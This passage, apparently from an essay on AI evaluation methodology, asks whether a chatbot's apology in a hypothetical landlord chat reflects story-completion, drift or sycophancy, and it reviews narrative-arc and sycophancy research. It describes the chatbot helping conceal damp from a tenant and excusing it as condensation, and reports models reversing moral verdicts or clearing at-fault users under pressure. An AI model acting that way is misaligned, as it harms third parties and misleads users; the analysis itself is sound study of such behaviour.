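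Readers weren't especially keen on this arc either. Reagan and colleagues found that the most successful arcs, measured by downloads, were Icarus, Oedipus, and two "man in a hole" arcs in a row. Icarus and Oedipus both end with a fall. A few very popular books influence the result, and downloads from a free library are a rough measure of what people like and an even rougher measure of what a language model has read. Still, the study gives little support to the argument that models favour repentant endings because the public favours happy ones.

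### What the curves miss

A score built from single words doesn't reflect who did what. "The landlord misled the tenant" and "the tenant misled the landlord" get the same score because they contain the same words. Literary scholars had argued about this kind of scoring a year earlier, over a program by Matthew Jockers that plotted the mood of novels. Annie Swafford's *Problems with the Syuzhet Package* disputed his claim to have found six or seven archetypal plot shapes. She objected that looking up words one by one was well behind the state of the art and mishandled negation and sarcasm. Sagi and Jones's program made the same sort of mistake when it rated as fairly positive the sentence saying that the bereaved teacher could "look forward to graduating with scads of debt".

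The problem is worse for remorse, because expressing it takes unhappy words. An apology for helping to hide a danger from a family, with a child in hospital, is full of them. Message 40 could easily be the lowest point of the chat on a word-based curve, even though the chatbot's moral stance improves there.

Smoothing can also change the shape of a curve. Jockers's program used a Fourier transform, which represents a curve as a sum of waves, and kept only the slowest waves. Enderle recounts in *A Plot of Brownian Noise* that when Swafford replaced the last third of a book's scores with a flat line, the smoothed curve came out nearly identical. Schmidt (2015) argued in *Commodius vici of recirculation* that this was the wrong kind of smoothing for plots. The waves all repeat, so the method treats the end of a book as if it led back into the beginning and pulls the two towards the same level.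 This is a serious error for anyone studying endings, because a chat that turned bad and stayed bad could appear to recover. Jockers accepted that the filter had not performed satisfactorily. Underwood (2015) made a more basic complaint in *why its hard for syuzhet to be right or wrong yet*, that it was hard to judge an exploratory tool when nobody had yet stated a thesis for it to support.

Reagan and colleagues used a moving average, which avoids the loop, and tested whether their arcs were artefacts. They shuffled the words of every book into "word salad" and generated "nonsense" versions with a simple model that picks each word based on the one before. Neither kind of text had arcs like those of the real books. The basic curves accounted for much less of the variation, and in the clustering the last two groups to merge were 1,400 apart, compared with 7,000 for real books.

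In a response to the early version, Enderle showed that this comparison between real and shuffled books is weaker than it looks. A shuffled book has much the same mix of words in every window, so its curve barely moves. Enderle found the same contrast between random curves and random curves shrunk to a tenth of their height, so the tests may show only that mood varies more in real books than in shuffled ones.

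The more serious objection concerns the six shapes themselves. Enderle generated 2,000 random walks, curves in which each point equals the previous point plus a random step, so that

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t .$$

Such a curve has no plot, but singular value decomposition of the whole set produced smooth waves almost identical to the published modes. This follows from a known theorem, and the Kolář lab in Prague made the same point about the six arcs, drawing on earlier physics work on random motion. Enderle also took random noise, in which neighbouring points are unrelated, and averaged it over a moving window. When the window was half the length of the series, the smooth waves appeared again. When it was one fifth, the first six curves still looked like those waves, but the next six did not. A window of 10,000 words is half the length of the shortest books in the published study and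 a fifth the length of a 50,000-word book.

Enderle acknowledged not having shown that novels are random walks. In a further test, Enderle hid three invented plot shapes in random walks, and the decomposition immediately picked up their irregular forms. If novels shared a few distinctive shapes of that sort, it should have found them in the books too. In the published version, Reagan and colleagues used only shuffled and generated text for comparison, arguing that a random walk is not a written story without a plot. Schmidt, in *plot arceology emotion and tension*, thought a random walk was the minimum comparison, because a paragraph usually has much the same mood as the one before it. Schmidt and Enderle have the stronger argument, so an evaluator can't use the frequency of "man in a hole" to judge how strongly a culture's stories lean towards redemption.

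The landlord's chat is too short for this method. Its forty messages of about a hundred words each come to 4,000 words, less than half of one window, and Reagan and colleagues say that word lists usually do worse than chance on individual sentences.

### Masterplots in real chatbot conversations

Close reading avoids these problems but has others. In 2026, narrative scholars analysed dialogues with chatbots and described a strategy they call affirmative narration, which they think keeps users engaged. They describe three mechanisms: the chatbot leads the user to see it as an intelligent and reliable character, the dialogue activates masterplots, and the characters and masterplots together may both affirm the user and isolate them from other people. The cases range from a journalist's unsettling experiment to users who became delusional, or killed themselves, after long conversations.

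The idea fits Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT, which resemble the story of the unrecognised genius. It also suggests a reading of message 40 that someone looking only for redemption would miss. If the landlord is the person who faces up to the truth and the chatbot is the companion she has brought to its senses, the apology flatters her. A vow prompted by her distress makes her the cause of something good when she has reason to feel she caused something bad.

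Case studies like these show that masterplots can be found in real chats, but not how often, because scholars choose such cases for their alarming outcomes. Knowing how a conversation ended also makes it easier to find a plot that leads there. And finding a masterplot doesn't show what effect it had. The landlord's chatbot might have apologised in the same words even if the chat had been much less like a story, and reading one transcript can't rule that out.

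### Coding the landlord's chat

A coding procedure can at least guard against hindsight bias. The evaluator writes down six marks of a redemption plot, with a rule for identifying each, and gives the transcript to two coders who don't know what the study is about and can't see each other's answers. The coders should also get other chats, some of them dull. They first read only messages 1 to 39, and see message 40 after handing in their answers.

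| Mark | Rule | In the landlord's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | The chatbot does something a decent adviser would not do | Message 6, and the later reply blaming condensation |
| Accusation | Someone holds the chatbot responsible for harm | Message 39, at most by implication |
| Admission | The chatbot states what it did and that it was wrong | Message 40 |
| Remorse | The chatbot expresses regret for the effect on others | Message 40 |
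| Vow | The chatbot commits itself to acting differently | Message 40 |
| Proof of change | The chatbot acts differently in a similar situation, or starts to repair the harm | Missing |

Coders will disagree about two of these. Some may not mark message 6 on a first reading, because letting agents normally write phrases like "freshly painted" and "period character". If they mark it only after seeing the hospital news, that is worth recording, because it means they saw a wrong only when the plot required one. The other is the accusation, since the landlord never blames the chatbot. She says that she feels sick about it, and the doctor has asked about mould. A strict coder would leave the mark out and note that the chatbot accused itself.

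The transcript meets neither half of the rule for proof of change. It ends before the landlord can ask for another listing, so the chatbot has no chance to refuse. The chatbot could have begun repairs in message 40 by drafting a letter to warn the tenant or an honest description of the back bedroom, but it wrote only about itself. The chat therefore follows a redemption plot only as far as the vow. Even a refusal in message 41 could be either a real change or the next step in the plot, because a reformed character would also refuse.

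The evaluator then checks whether the coders agree by more than luck. Cohen's kappa is a common measure,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the proportion of messages on which they agree and $p_e$ is the proportion expected if each had placed the same number of marks at random. Say each coder marks a breach in 6 of the chatbot's 20 messages, and 5 of the 6 are the same. They agree on 18 messages out of 20, chance would give 58%, and $\kappa$ is 0.76, which is respectable. Now say each finds a single vow, but in different messages. They still agree on 18 out of 20, but $\kappa$ is slightly below zero. With marks as rare as vows, a high percentage of agreement means nothing, and the evaluator needs many transcripts before the figure is worth reporting.

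A language model could do the coding more cheaply. Liu, Joshi and Dawson describe several projects of this kind, including one in which GPT-3.5 sorted clauses into events, subjective experiences and background information. But if models tend to complete redemption plots, a model used as a coder may label transcripts as redemption too readily, and a second copy would make the same errors, so at least one coder should be human.

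Next come the arcs. Because word lists fail on short messages, people should do the scoring, and they should score the landlord and the chatbot separately. Mood and moral stance also need separate scales. With invented scores from −2 to +2, the chat might look like this:

| Messages | Landlord's mood | Chatbot's mood | Chatbot's moral stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 5–20 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
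| 21–38 | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| 39–40 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

Both mood scores end at their lowest point, so a program that averaged them would classify the chat as a tragedy. Only the last column falls and then recovers, as in a redemption plot, and its final score is based entirely on words.

A fall and recovery can also easily happen by chance. If the evaluator shuffles three stages with different scores, the middle one will be lowest a third of the time. If the score instead drifts up or down at random between stages, it will fall and then rise a quarter of the time. Shuffling the turns is still a useful first check, but it removes the continuity of a real conversation. The evaluator should therefore also shuffle the changes in score between turns and rebuild the curve from those, which is closer to the random walk that Schmidt and Enderle recommend.

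Neither check reveals much about a transcript that somebody picked because of its ending. If only the last of the chatbot's 20 messages, message 40, is repentant, a random shuffle would put it last one time in 20, which looks significant at the usual 5% threshold. But any chat with a single apology at the end would give the same result, even one about a recipe error. A fair comparison uses a batch of chats that the evaluator selected by how they begin.

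The order of the marks is weak evidence for a similar reason. Breach, accusation and admission come in the same order in a redemption plot as in almost any complaint, since people don't normally complain about a thing before it happens. If a customer complains about a misdelivered parcel and the company's chatbot apologises and promises to do better, the chat may have every mark up to the vow. The transcripts given to the coders should therefore include some ordinary complaints. If the landlord's chat gets the same marks as the parcel chat, its resemblance to a redemption plot explains little, because the chatbot may just be responding as chatbots do when something has gone wrong.

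A better test could adapt an idea from Schmidt's post. To find out whether plots are predictable, he suggested stopping readers partway through a book and asking whether the next five pages would be happier or sadder. The evaluator can stop new readers at messages 10, 20, 30 and 38 and ask what the chatbot will do if the landlord brings bad news about the flat. Readers who already expect a confession at message 30 are responding to the shape of the chat, as the story-completion explanation requires. If they expect one only after reading message 39, the evaluator can't yet tell whether the plot or the news led them to expect it.

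## How often models supply a moral ending unprompted

Suppose most readers who stop at message 30 already expect the chatbot to confess. The chat then has a recognisable story arc, but the evaluator still doesn't know the base rate, which is how often the model ends such chats with a confession. If the base rate is high, the model would probably have written something like message 40 whether or not the landlord's news contained a good reason to, so the apology is weak evidence that the reason mattered.

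### What a high base rate does to the evidence

Compare two hypotheses about the landlord's chat, using invented figures. Under one, only the story affects the model, which then produces a turnaround in 60% of runs. Under the other, sound reasons affect it as well, and it produces one in 70%. By Bayes' rule, seeing a turnaround multiplies the odds that the reasons mattered by

$$\frac{0.70}{0.60} \approx 1.17 .$$

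An evaluator who started at even odds would move only to 54% after seeing an apology. A missing apology would be slightly stronger evidence in the other direction, multiplying the odds by $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$. If the base rate were lower, the same apology would be much stronger evidence.

| Turnarounds from story alone | Turnarounds with sound reasons too | Odds multiplied by | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
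| 60% | 70% | 1.17 | 54% |
| 30% | 70% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 5% | 70% | 14 | 93% |

Even if the evaluator knew that reasons raise the rate of turnarounds from 60% to 70%, this particular apology probably didn't depend on them. If reasons never prevent an apology, then of the roughly 70 turnarounds in a hundred runs with reasons, about 60 would have happened anyway. Only the other 10, or 14% of the turnarounds, would have depended on the reasons.

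Rerunning the chat helps, but detecting a small difference takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance threshold, the evaluator would need about 350 runs with the reasons and 350 without. If the rates were 5% and 70%, a dozen of each would normally be enough.

### Endings in fiction written to order

Most of the figures on how models end their writing come from stories that people asked them to write. The early figures concern happy endings. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the genres and disguised openings of 819 recent films and had it write a synopsis for each. Annotators judged how the protagonist's fortunes changed in 440 of the human and machine synopses. More than half of GPT-4's had the "man in a hole" shape, a fall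 followed by a rise, which is one of the six emotional arcs. Two shapes that end badly, a steady fall and a fall interrupted by a temporary rise, made up 24% of the human synopses and 3% of GPT-4's.

Using human judges avoids the faults of word lists, but these judges were assessing the protagonist's fortune rather than conduct.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring moral endings. They took 10,272 published short stories and had a model write a prompt from each one. Five other models then wrote their own stories from the same prompts, which gave 61,608 stories in all, averaging about 4,750 words. To find structural differences, the researchers had a model compare 600 of the stories and propose questions about plot, character, setting and so on. Removing near-duplicates left 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for every story. Two people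 checked 240 of its answers. Their agreement with the model averaged a kappa of 0.84, higher than their agreement with each other (0.74).

Several of the largest gaps concern how stories end and whether they spell out a moral.

| Feature of the story | Human authors | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Inner understanding or acceptance resolves the main events | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist's choice decides the resolution | 46% | 69% |
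| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters debate philosophical questions | 34% | 59% |
| The story presents the protagonist as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

The first three rows resemble message 40, in which the chatbot reaches an understanding, decides to change and states the lesson. The last row fits a redemption plot less well. Such a plot needs a character who has done wrong and can still improve, and the models wrote fewer of these characters than people did, perhaps for the same reason that they play villains poorly.

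None of these features measures redemption directly. A widow who comes to terms with a death, for example, reaches a resolution through inner acceptance without having done anything wrong. One of the 304 questions offers "transformation/redemption" as a type of plot, but Russell and colleagues give no rate for it and don't include it in their core features, the ones that best separate human stories from machine ones. A core feature had to show a gap of at least 20 points, similar rates across the five models, and a steady contribution to the classifier, so redemption must have failed on at least one of these. They released the answers for every story, so anyone can count how often "transformation/redemption" was chosen.

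Because of how the core features were chosen, the table lists some of the biggest differences among hundreds of comparisons. Most of the other differences are smaller or less consistent.

These endings also may not be entirely unprompted. The instructions for writing the prompts called for each story's "essence / theme / style", and one published example requires events that end up "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model given this prompt will naturally write a change of heart and probably mention it. The human author had no such prompt and could leave the change for readers to notice. The prompts may therefore explain some of the gap in stated themes.

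Story length may also affect the rates in the table. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 wrote about 3,000 words on average, roughly half what the prompts requested, and a short story has less room for subplots and loose ends. Russell and colleagues showed that their classifier works equally well on human and machine stories of matched length. Length therefore isn't the main way to tell the two apart, but this result doesn't show what the rates would be at equal length.

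The five models also differed from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated events less than any other source and favoured quiet endings and epilogues. GPT-5.4 subverted readers' expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27–36% for the other models, and tended to leave reconciliations partial or ambiguous. Gemini 3 Flash used the bleakest settings and wrote the tidiest endings. A classifier given only a story's structure identified its source 68% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The evaluator therefore can't use one model's base rate for another. For example, an apology that settles everything may be more typical of Gemini 3 Flash than of GPT-5.4.

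### The same stories before and after post-training

If models took their endings straight from human fiction, a base model should end stories much as people do, and post-training should make little difference. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of one openly available model, OLMo 32B: the base model, and the model after each of three successive stages of post-training. These stages were supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that can be checked automatically. Each version continued the same 3,353 human stories, mostly from *The New Yorker*, from points between 40% and 90% of the way through. The study then compared the continuations with the original text.

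They measured how far the topic moved from each sentence to the next, and how much those jumps varied in size. A writer who spends a page in one kitchen and then skips ten years scores high on variation. For the *New Yorker* stories, the base model scored 8% below the human authors. Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap to 15% and preference optimisation to 22%, and the last stage did not widen it further. The average jump did not shrink, so the post-trained models moved as far through their topics as people did, but in more even steps.

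A classifier also labelled the main emotion in each sentence.

| Share of sentences, *New Yorker* stories | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors, and the fully post-trained model wrote far less. Sadness and warmth, the feelings an apology usually expresses, stayed fairly stable after supervised fine-tuning.

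Some of the contrast with the base model may come from the set-up. The base model received only the story so far, whereas the others were also told to continue it "to its conclusion". Li and colleagues acknowledge that their first comparison mixes the effects of training and this instruction. The base model's sentences also averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 for the human authors. A longer sentence has more chances to include something the classifier will label as conflict, so the 47% may be too high. The differences among the three post-trained versions are more reliable because all three had the same instructions.

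The drop below human levels may also be unusually large in OLMo. Li and colleagues ran a simpler before-and-after comparison on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Post-training again reduced the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in every case. But for the *New Yorker* stories, these models ended up at 33% to 39%, not far below the human 41%, while OLMo fell to about 20%.

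The study can't show whether post-training makes characters more repentant. The classifier had a label for remorse, but its test set contained only ten remorseful sentences, and the classifier found four of them. The study also didn't code how the stories ended.

Even so, if post-trained models avoid conflict more than human authors do, then human fiction alone can't show how a chatbot is likely to continue a story, and counting repentant endings in novels won't give the evaluator a base rate. If post-training instilled a preference for calm, it would also be harder to tell whether a chatbot is completing a story or returning to its default behavior.

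### Redemption or a calmer reconciliation

A collection of 11,800 stories from a single model contains very little redemption. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". In most of them, a woman returns to her small home town from a stressful job in the city and learns that people are forgetting their history, or that a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. She organises a festival, the community revives, and she decides to stay. The Norwegian version may add forest spirits, and in a Ghanaian one, young people absorbed in their phones learn the traditional dances.

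This plot has a problem, a change of heart and a lesson, but hardly anyone has done wrong. The heroine reconnects with something she had lost and doesn't need to be forgiven. Rettberg and Wigers found that the model sanitised real conflicts and favoured nostalgia and reconciliation. Naming a nationality in the prompt invites stories about heritage, which may explain the festivals but not why the conflicts are so minor. The model was small even for its time, so later models may write a wider range of stories.

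*Reading Models’ Self-Defense*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, found that models also smoothed over conflict when assessing their own choices. Six models each picked 20 story constraints from a library of 200, then judged whether they were compatible. Across about 2,970 responses, the models commonly denied any conflict in advance or presented it as "productive friction". In the landlord's chat, the same habit would lead the chatbot to defend the condensation message, perhaps by saying that it had kept the tenant calm while the landlord investigated. The comparison is loose, because choosing awkward story constraints is not a moral wrong, but the finding suggests that a model can remove tension by excusing itself as well as by confessing.

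The default ending in these studies looks more like reconciliation than redemption. If message 40 had followed it, the chatbot might have comforted the landlord, suggested treating the wall, and helped her write a kind letter to the tenant. Everyone would have ended on better terms without anyone confessing. Instead, the chatbot blames itself and makes a vow, without offering to repair anything. On this evidence, message 40 is less typical of models than their frequent happy endings would suggest.

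However, these stories may contain little repentance only because they contain little wrongdoing. People normally have to apologise before they can reconcile, so a model that tends to write reconciliations might also write a confession whenever the earlier text includes wrongdoing. A prompt that describes wrongdoing and leaves the ending open would test this.

Raipola, Mäkelä and colleagues used almost exactly this kind of prompt. Their dataset, published in April 2026, contains 60 texts of about 250 words based on the sentence "Someone makes a mistake." They chose it because it introduces a breach in Bruner's sense without specifying who is responsible, how serious it is or how things turn out. ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Copilot each responded five times to each of three wordings. The first asked for a "compelling story", the second asked for a "story", and the third only asked the model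 to write about the sentence. If the third wording still produces a plot with a lesson at the end, the request for a story can't be the cause.

The dataset includes the stories but doesn't code their endings. An evaluator could check them for the marks of a redemption plot in an afternoon. Many of the mistakes in the stories may not be moral ones, so a story in which a wrong number leads to a friendship should count as having a happy ending, not a moral one. For DeepSeek, the file also includes the planning text the model wrote before each story, which would show whether the plan already called for a lesson.

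The dataset is too small to give precise rates. If 36 of the 60 texts ended in a moral turnaround, the 95% interval would run from about 47% to 71%. For a single model, 9 out of 15 would give an interval of 36% to 80%, which covers both a strong tendency and a mild one. Raipola and colleagues designed the collection for close reading, which needs fewer texts. But the prompt is short and cheap to run, so an evaluator could send it to the landlord's model several hundred times.

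### From commissioned fiction to conversation

Even a precise rate for how often models add moral endings to fiction might not apply to a chat. When a model writes a whole story, it produces the wrongdoing, the discovery and the remorse itself, and the user has asked for an ending. The landlord, by contrast, asked for letting advice and wrote half the conversation. The wrongdoer was also the chatbot's own persona, and a model might be more or less likely to apologise in its own voice than to write an apology from a fictional adviser.

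*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) studied stories that people wrote by taking turns with one of four models, with ten turns each of 25 to 30 words. Of these stories, 87 were suitable for analysis. A program scored how positive or negative each turn was. The models followed their partners' mood more closely than the partners followed theirs. When a person's turn was one point more negative, the model's reply was on average 0.23 points more negative. The corresponding figure for people replying to models was 0.09.

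The models' turns were also slightly more positive overall than the human ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the four models differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's turns were more negative on average than the human ones, while those of GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 were clearly more positive. The landlord's model, whichever it was, therefore may not have had a general tendency to make things more positive.

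Fundal and Bizzoni also measured how new each turn was by checking how much the earlier story helped another language model predict it. The human turns were much less predictable, and the models mostly elaborated on what people had introduced. Likewise, in message 40, the chatbot built an apology out of the hospital, the doctor's question and the landlord's guilt, all of which she had brought up herself. On this evidence, a model would seldom introduce repentance without a cue from the user. Moral endings may therefore be much rarer in chats than in commissioned fiction, except where the user has already written most of the plot.

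This corpus is limited evidence about the landlord's chat. Both writers knew the story would end after ten turns each, which gave the model a reason to wrap things up that it wouldn't have in an open-ended chat. Fundal and Bizzoni had no pairs of human writers for comparison, so people might follow each other's mood just as closely. They also didn't classify the endings, so a more positive final turn could be a joke, a rescue or an apology.

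### Measuring the rate for the model at hand

None of these figures can be assumed to hold for the landlord's model, so the evaluator has to measure the rate on that model, using the same version and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), with saved memory switched off. The evaluator should define a turnaround before measuring. A reasonable rule would require an admission, remorse and a vow in a single reply, which would exclude "Sorry for the confusion."

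The next step is to collect conversations, chosen by how they begin, in which the model helps with something a decent adviser would refuse. They should cover different situations, such as the car dealer's faulty brakes and the caterer's bad chicken. The most important rate is how often the model turns around in chats that are shaped like a redemption plot but contain no good reason to change course. Those chats take some care to write, and two simpler rates are worth measuring first. One is how often the model turns around when the user's last message is a routine request, such as a listing for the parking space, since any turnaround there is unprompted. The other is how readily the model apologises in general, measured in chats where the user brings an ordinary complaint and nobody is hurt.

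The evaluator can either keep the transcript up to the user's last message and generate only the next reply, many times over, or have a simulated user hold the whole conversation from the start. In the second case, the chatbot may refuse at message 5, leaving no misconduct to reverse later. Suppose it goes along with the concealment in 30% of runs and turns around in 60% of those. Only 18% of all runs then contain a turnaround, but 60% is the right figure for the landlord's transcript, because the concealment had already happened in her chat.

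Repeated replies to one transcript are not independent evidence, since some transcripts will produce apologies much more readily than others. With $n$ replies in total, $m$ per transcript, and a correlation of $\rho$ between replies to the same transcript, the sample is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. If $\rho$ is 0.3, a thousand replies spread over 50 transcripts are worth about 150. The same thousand spread over 200 transcripts are worth about 450, so it is better to write more conversations than to rerun a few favourites.

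Coding errors matter most when turnarounds are rare. Suppose the coders miss 10% of real turnarounds and wrongly mark 10% of other replies. A true rate of 5% will then look like 14%, because most of the marked replies are false alarms, while a true rate of 70% will look like 66%. The odds multiplier would appear to be 4.7 when it is really 14. If the evaluator has measured both kinds of error on a sample with known answers, the true rate can be recovered from

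$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}},$$

which here gives $(0.14 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.05$.

Finally, the evaluator can run the "Someone makes a mistake" prompt on the same model and code the stories by the same rule. If characters repent in most of the stories, but the chatbot persona rarely repents in chats with the same kind of wrong, then a tendency to write redemption in fiction does not explain the turnaround at message 40. If both rates are high, story completion remains a serious candidate, but so does anything else that fiction and chat have in common, including the persona that post-training produced.

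## Ruling out drift, agreement with the user and return to default

A base rate shows how often the landlord's model apologizes in chats like hers, but not why. These chats are long, end with an upset user, and consist mostly of the chatbot acting in ways its training discourages. Any of these features could lead to an apology even if the model isn't completing a story arc.

### Drift and the pull of earlier replies

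Models can change over a long conversation even when nobody tries to change them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Each pair was either two copies of the same model or two different models. Ko and Geiping turned every reply into a list of 384 numbers that reflects its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic.

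All the debates began in roughly the same region of this space. As they went on, copies of the same model moved towards a region typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. This also happened when both copies had neutral roles, and repeats with different random seeds ended in similar places.

The end states are mostly ways of talking. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, Grok 4.1 kept rebutting its partner, and Nemotron agreed forcefully with nearly everything. These end states seem to depend more on the model than on the topic, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers subtracted each topic's average, which removes some of the topic's influence in advance. They also treat a separation score above 1 as a sign that a model's end states differ from those of its nearest neighbour. That score divides the average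 squared distance between the two models' end points by the first model's own spread, so it can't fall below 1, and two identical sets of points would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence.

None of these end states is repentance. With neutral roles, each model settled at its own level of support for the statements and did not become more extreme. When different models debated, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften towards neutrality, some GPT opposers became supporters, and Grok kept its position. A model that softens, or that tends to comment on the conversation, might eventually remark on its own part in hiding the damp. But it would probably do so gradually, and it should show the same tendency in an equally long chat about paint colours. The speed of drift also varies by model. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in long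 coding sessions and found that some models drifted almost at once and one hardly at all. The landlord's chatbot was still cheerful in message 38, so gradual drift is a poor explanation of message 40.

Earlier replies can also hold a model in place. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, put series of similar questions to three open models and recorded whether each reply showed a given behaviour, such as refusing. For refusals, their measure of persistence is

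$$T = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{just refused}) + P(\text{comply} \mid \text{just complied}).$$

If the previous reply makes no difference, $T$ is 1. Across six sets of questions on refusal, sycophancy and factual errors, $T$ averaged 1.31. Refusal persisted most. On one set, models refused again 90% of the time after refusing and complied again 67% of the time after complying, so $T$ was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57.

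Part of this persistence comes from the questions, since harmful questions tend to follow one another. Simhi and colleagues therefore tested one model, Llama 3.1, by keeping the question the same and varying only what the model had done before it. Adding up their figures gives a $T$ for refusal of 1.17 on one set of questions and 1.05 on the other. Most of the original effect may therefore be due to similar questions, although this compares one model with an average of three. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, the effect of earlier replies largely disappeared.

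In the landlord's chat, 19 compliant replies should therefore make another one somewhat more likely. A turnaround goes against that tendency, so something in message 39 probably triggered it. In the refusal tests, models went from complying to refusing about a third of the time and from refusing to complying about a tenth of the time, which contradicts the conjecture in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that a model can switch from good to bad but not back. However, the questions in those tests were openly harmful, unlike a request for an appealing listing.

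After message 40, the habit makes refusal more likely. If the landlord asks for another misleading listing in message 41, the chatbot may refuse partly because its last reply was a kind of refusal. Putting a few messages about the parking space before the request would make the test fairer.

### Agreement with the user

The landlord was already sorry when the chatbot apologised. To judge how much her remorse influenced the apology, the evaluator needs to know when models give way to other people's views on moral questions. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale between two options, first on their own and then after being given someone else's view.

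Their first study varied how far the new view was from the model's own. When models were given an argument for a position one or two points away, they typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap, but at four points or more they closed only 7% to 24%. In 157 trials at those longer distances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the recommended answer. The pattern did not appear on factual questions, though there were only 17 of those.

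Sycophancy could still explain message 40, even though the model went from hiding damp to condemning it, because the distance that matters is between the user's view and the model's own judgment, which may differ from its conduct. If a fresh copy of the model already considers it wrong to hide damp from a tenant, it can easily agree with the landlord's guilt. The evaluator should therefore first ask a fresh copy whether hiding damp is wrong.

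In their second study, Wang and Koch kept the view the same and varied who it was attributed to. GPT-4o came to prefer a position it had not chosen in 91% of trials when the prompt presented it as the model's own previous answer, in 44% when it was the user's, and in 17% when it was another AI's. Most of the effect depended on the word "your". The effect was much weaker in newer models, which adopted a supposed earlier answer of their own in 12% to 42% of trials. After adopting a position, most models kept it in 26% to 47% of cases when given a counterargument for their original view, and the source of the position no longer made much difference. The landlord's chatbot really had written the earlier replies, so on this evidence it may have been somewhat inclined to defend them. The same tendency could later lead it to keep its vow when she objected, without any deeper change in the model.

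The third study put a model in a group with three other copies of itself, which argued for or against its first answer. Two weaker models lost confidence steadily as opposition grew. The five stronger ones stayed confident against a majority, and three of them were most confident when they had one ally against two opponents. Some of the five gave way only when the opposition was unanimous. In the landlord's chat, she was the chatbot's ally until message 39, when she reported that she felt sick and that a doctor was asking about mould. After that, nobody in the conversation still defended the concealment. If she had added that her letting agent saw nothing wrong with it, a model that responds to unanimity might have kept its position. This is only a guess, because the study measured ratings rather than open conversation.

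*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test, without arguments. It showed 13 models pictures and asked whether the behaviour in each was morally wrong. Whatever the model answered, the next message disagreed and offered no new evidence. Open models reversed their verdicts in 34% of cases on one set of pictures and 43% on another. Proprietary models averaged 7% and 16%, and GPT-4o reversed only 2.5% of its verdicts on the first set.

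Rabby and colleagues report that most of these reversals went from "morally right" to "morally wrong", meaning that the models came to condemn behaviour they had first accepted. Some of the smallest models called nearly everything wrong after a challenge, which looks more like a breakdown than a judgment. A few models, including GPT-4o mini, became more lenient instead. Models that corrected more of their mistakes also abandoned more of their correct answers. A stricter verdict after a complaint is weak evidence of moral insight, because many models give one when the user merely objects.

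The two-turn test fits the landlord's chat imperfectly because she did not object to anything the chatbot had done. Studies of how models treat a user who may be at fault are more relevant. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent verdicts on posts from Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, with what the same models told the poster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least affected of the seven models, still cleared the poster in 28% of the cases where it had independently found them at fault, and it never blamed a poster it had independently cleared. A sycophantic reply to the landlord might therefore try to relieve her guilt rather than share it. Message 40 could do that indirectly, since a chatbot that takes the blame leaves less for her. A line such as "you couldn't have known" would be a clearer sign of sycophancy,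 because she knew about the damp from the start.

A good comparison also needs replies to messages that apply no pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) includes one condition with a neutral extra user message and another with no extra message. It also separates challenges that name the opposite verdict from those that only question the answer. In the landlord's chat, the evaluator could replace message 39 with "Thanks, that's useful", then with "Are you sure that was the right thing to do?" If the question alone produces the full apology, the child's illness was not necessary for it.

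Checking whether the apology goes away when the model is told not to be sycophantic can give a distorted result. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that such an instruction made Llama agree with users even more and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree.

### Where the agreement comes from

Researchers commonly blame sycophancy on preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. If that were right, a base model would be a good control, because it has had no such training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by measuring sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models.

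Three benchmarks covered factual answers under pressure, agreement with opinions, and advice on personal and moral matters. After supervised fine-tuning, every score was at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On personal and moral advice, for example, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% as a base model, 74.5% after fine-tuning and 73.7% after preference training.

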